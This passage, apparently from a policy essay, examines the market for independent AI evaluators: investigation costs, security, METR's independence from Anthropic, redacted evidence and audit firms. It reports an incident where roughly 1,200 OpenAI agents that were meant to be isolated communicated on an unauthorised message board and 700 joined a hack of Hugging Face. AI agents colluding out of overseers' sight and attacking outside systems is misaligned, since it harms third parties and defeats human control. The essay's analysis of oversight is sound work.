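The number of agreements may also understate METR's importance. METR investigated OpenAI's most serious incident of the year and had already assessed several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for that report. An evaluator with access to several companies can notice when one is taking a risk that the others avoid. Four evaluators with one client each could do this only by sharing confidential information. The overlap therefore has some benefit, but it also carries a risk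 of relying too much on METR.

### What an investigation costs

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 joined the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another research group. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used an estimated $400,000 in credits for its models (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). If all three were there for all six days, that is about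 $22,000 per person per day, far more than their salaries would have cost.

OpenAI spent much more on its own analysis, which had covered more than 7 billion logs by early August. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that this analysis used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, so the outside investigation used 3 to 10 percent as much. It was also narrower, concentrating on July 7 to July 13.

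Fully investigating why the agents behaved this way would take more than reading their messages. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggests *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests require at least partly retraining a model, which could cost far more than reading logs.

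Few non-profits could afford this, so the company under investigation is likely to supply the computing power. That gives the company some control over how thorough the investigation can be. The investigators also rely on the company's own models to read the evidence. As Kim and colleagues found with AI judges, models tend to be too generous to other models from the same company. The transcripts may also be unreliable. According to noze, 7 percent of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

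But these costs do not explain why a company would accept only one or two evaluators. Four investigations like METR's would have used about $1.6 million in credits, less than half the lowest estimate for OpenAI's own analysis. They would also take little staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week METR assessment at Anthropic that required about fifteen interviews. Four such assessments would require about 60 interviews, in a company with thousands of employees.

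The supply of evaluators is a tighter limit. METR has about 35 employees, and not all of them evaluate models. Embedding six people at each of the accord's six companies would take 36 evaluators, so METR could not cover them all without growing. If each company embedded three organisations with six people each, the companies would need 108 evaluators in total. Fewer than 108 people outside AI companies may currently have the right skills.

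### Security is cheaper for large evaluators

Like a single inspectorate, an evaluator that works with several companies is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) reports two incidents in its security update. In March, attackers stole a key to a paid service and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

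Much of this spending is the same whether an evaluator has one client or six. If a good security programme costs $3 million a year, an evaluator with six clients can recover it by charging each $500,000, while one with a single client must charge that client the full amount. Clients may also raise the minimum an evaluator has to spend. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic imposed security requirements on outside evaluators after its models caused incidents during testing. Such requirements are sensible, since the evaluator may be running a dangerous model on its own network, but they make it harder for a small group to start.

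Embedding evaluators in AI companies could lower this barrier. METR's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, which means many of the secrets they see never have to leave the company. A university team could do the same without building its own secure facility. But Anthropic owns the machines the evaluators use and can take them away.

Large firms may still spend heavily to get ahead. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, or $200 million a year. Suppose companies eventually spend $1 billion a year on outside evaluation. In Sutton's simple model, a market of that size supports ten evaluators if each must sink $10 million a year into competing, but only two if each must sink $200 million. This comparison is pessimistic,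 because much of Accenture's money will presumably pay for work on particular clients, which smaller rivals would not have to match.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot meaningfully check the company. The essay's most serious objection is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably require an auditor with similar ties to withdraw.

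Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which may be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient, but notes that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

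The objection about power is harder to answer. A bank cannot expel its government supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's staff know this, and that knowledge could influence them even if nobody mentioned it.

METR's defence rests mainly on openness. It publishes its findings, discloses its ties to the companies, and can reveal when a company has redacted something that mattered to METR's conclusions. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, but the disagreement was fairly mild, and METR's access has not yet been tested by a finding that would delay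 a profitable model.

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its own models. It also acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture.

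Some people at METR also doubt that anybody is ready to audit AI companies. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. On this view, evaluators are still doing research, and it would be a mistake to treat their reports as certificates.

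Gyges's complaint about METR's size is an argument for more evaluators. Political pressure may also favor more evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. A company that embedded evaluators with different funders and politics would be harder to accuse of picking sympathetic ones. But if the attacks only drove specialists out, the remaining evaluators might be less competent and no more independent.

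### When readers cannot see the evidence

Embedded evaluators can see much more than they can publish. METR carried out an assessment at Anthropic between August and October and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

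That is a reasonable concern, but everyone else then has to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, and could have said so without revealing the evidence. A second evaluator that examined only biological risks, as SecureBio might, would not provide this check. The AI Evaluator Forum's request for several organisations per company would therefore help most if at least two of them worked on the same question.

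Outside evaluators can sometimes publish their findings without heavy redaction. After the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Explaining how some agents misbehaved probably reveals less to competitors than explaining how a company speeds up its research. Developers might therefore admit many evaluators to investigate accidents but only a few to study their most valuable methods.

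Another restriction in OpenAI's November agreements prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that might embarrass it. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase, so it may widen access later.

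### Accountants and security auditors enter the market

Firms that already audit companies' finances or computer security could greatly increase the number of outside evaluators. They have thousands of trained staff who routinely test whether a company's controls work, which is what the accord calls for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a new joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI. The service combines a standard examination of how a company protects data with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

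The accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who runs the security audit firm Schellman, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless rivals who undercut them.

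Both firms would benefit from rules that favoured established auditors, much as the older certificate authorities would have benefited from a ban on cheap web certificates, but their concern may still be valid. Without a definition, any firm can enter, including one that helped design the controls it now audits. A strict definition would exclude such firms, but it could also exclude research groups that understand the models well and have never held an accounting licence.

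Accenture shows why an evaluator's size and independence may conflict. It could supply far more people than METR, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. But Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies had already announced a joint group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out an evaluator that does significant other business with the company it evaluates.

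More audit firms would not necessarily mean more people testing models. Desai says that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are necessary and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A large audit firm might therefore check an AI company's records itself and hire a specialist to test the model. If the six companies chose six different audit firms, and all six firms hired the same specialist, the Herfindahl index would be 1,667 for signed reports and 10,000 for testing.

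The December deadlines leave little time to find new specialists. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, which favours firms they already know. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the auditors are due to be in place. The first auditors may therefore have to agree on the scope of their work before they have any standards to check against.
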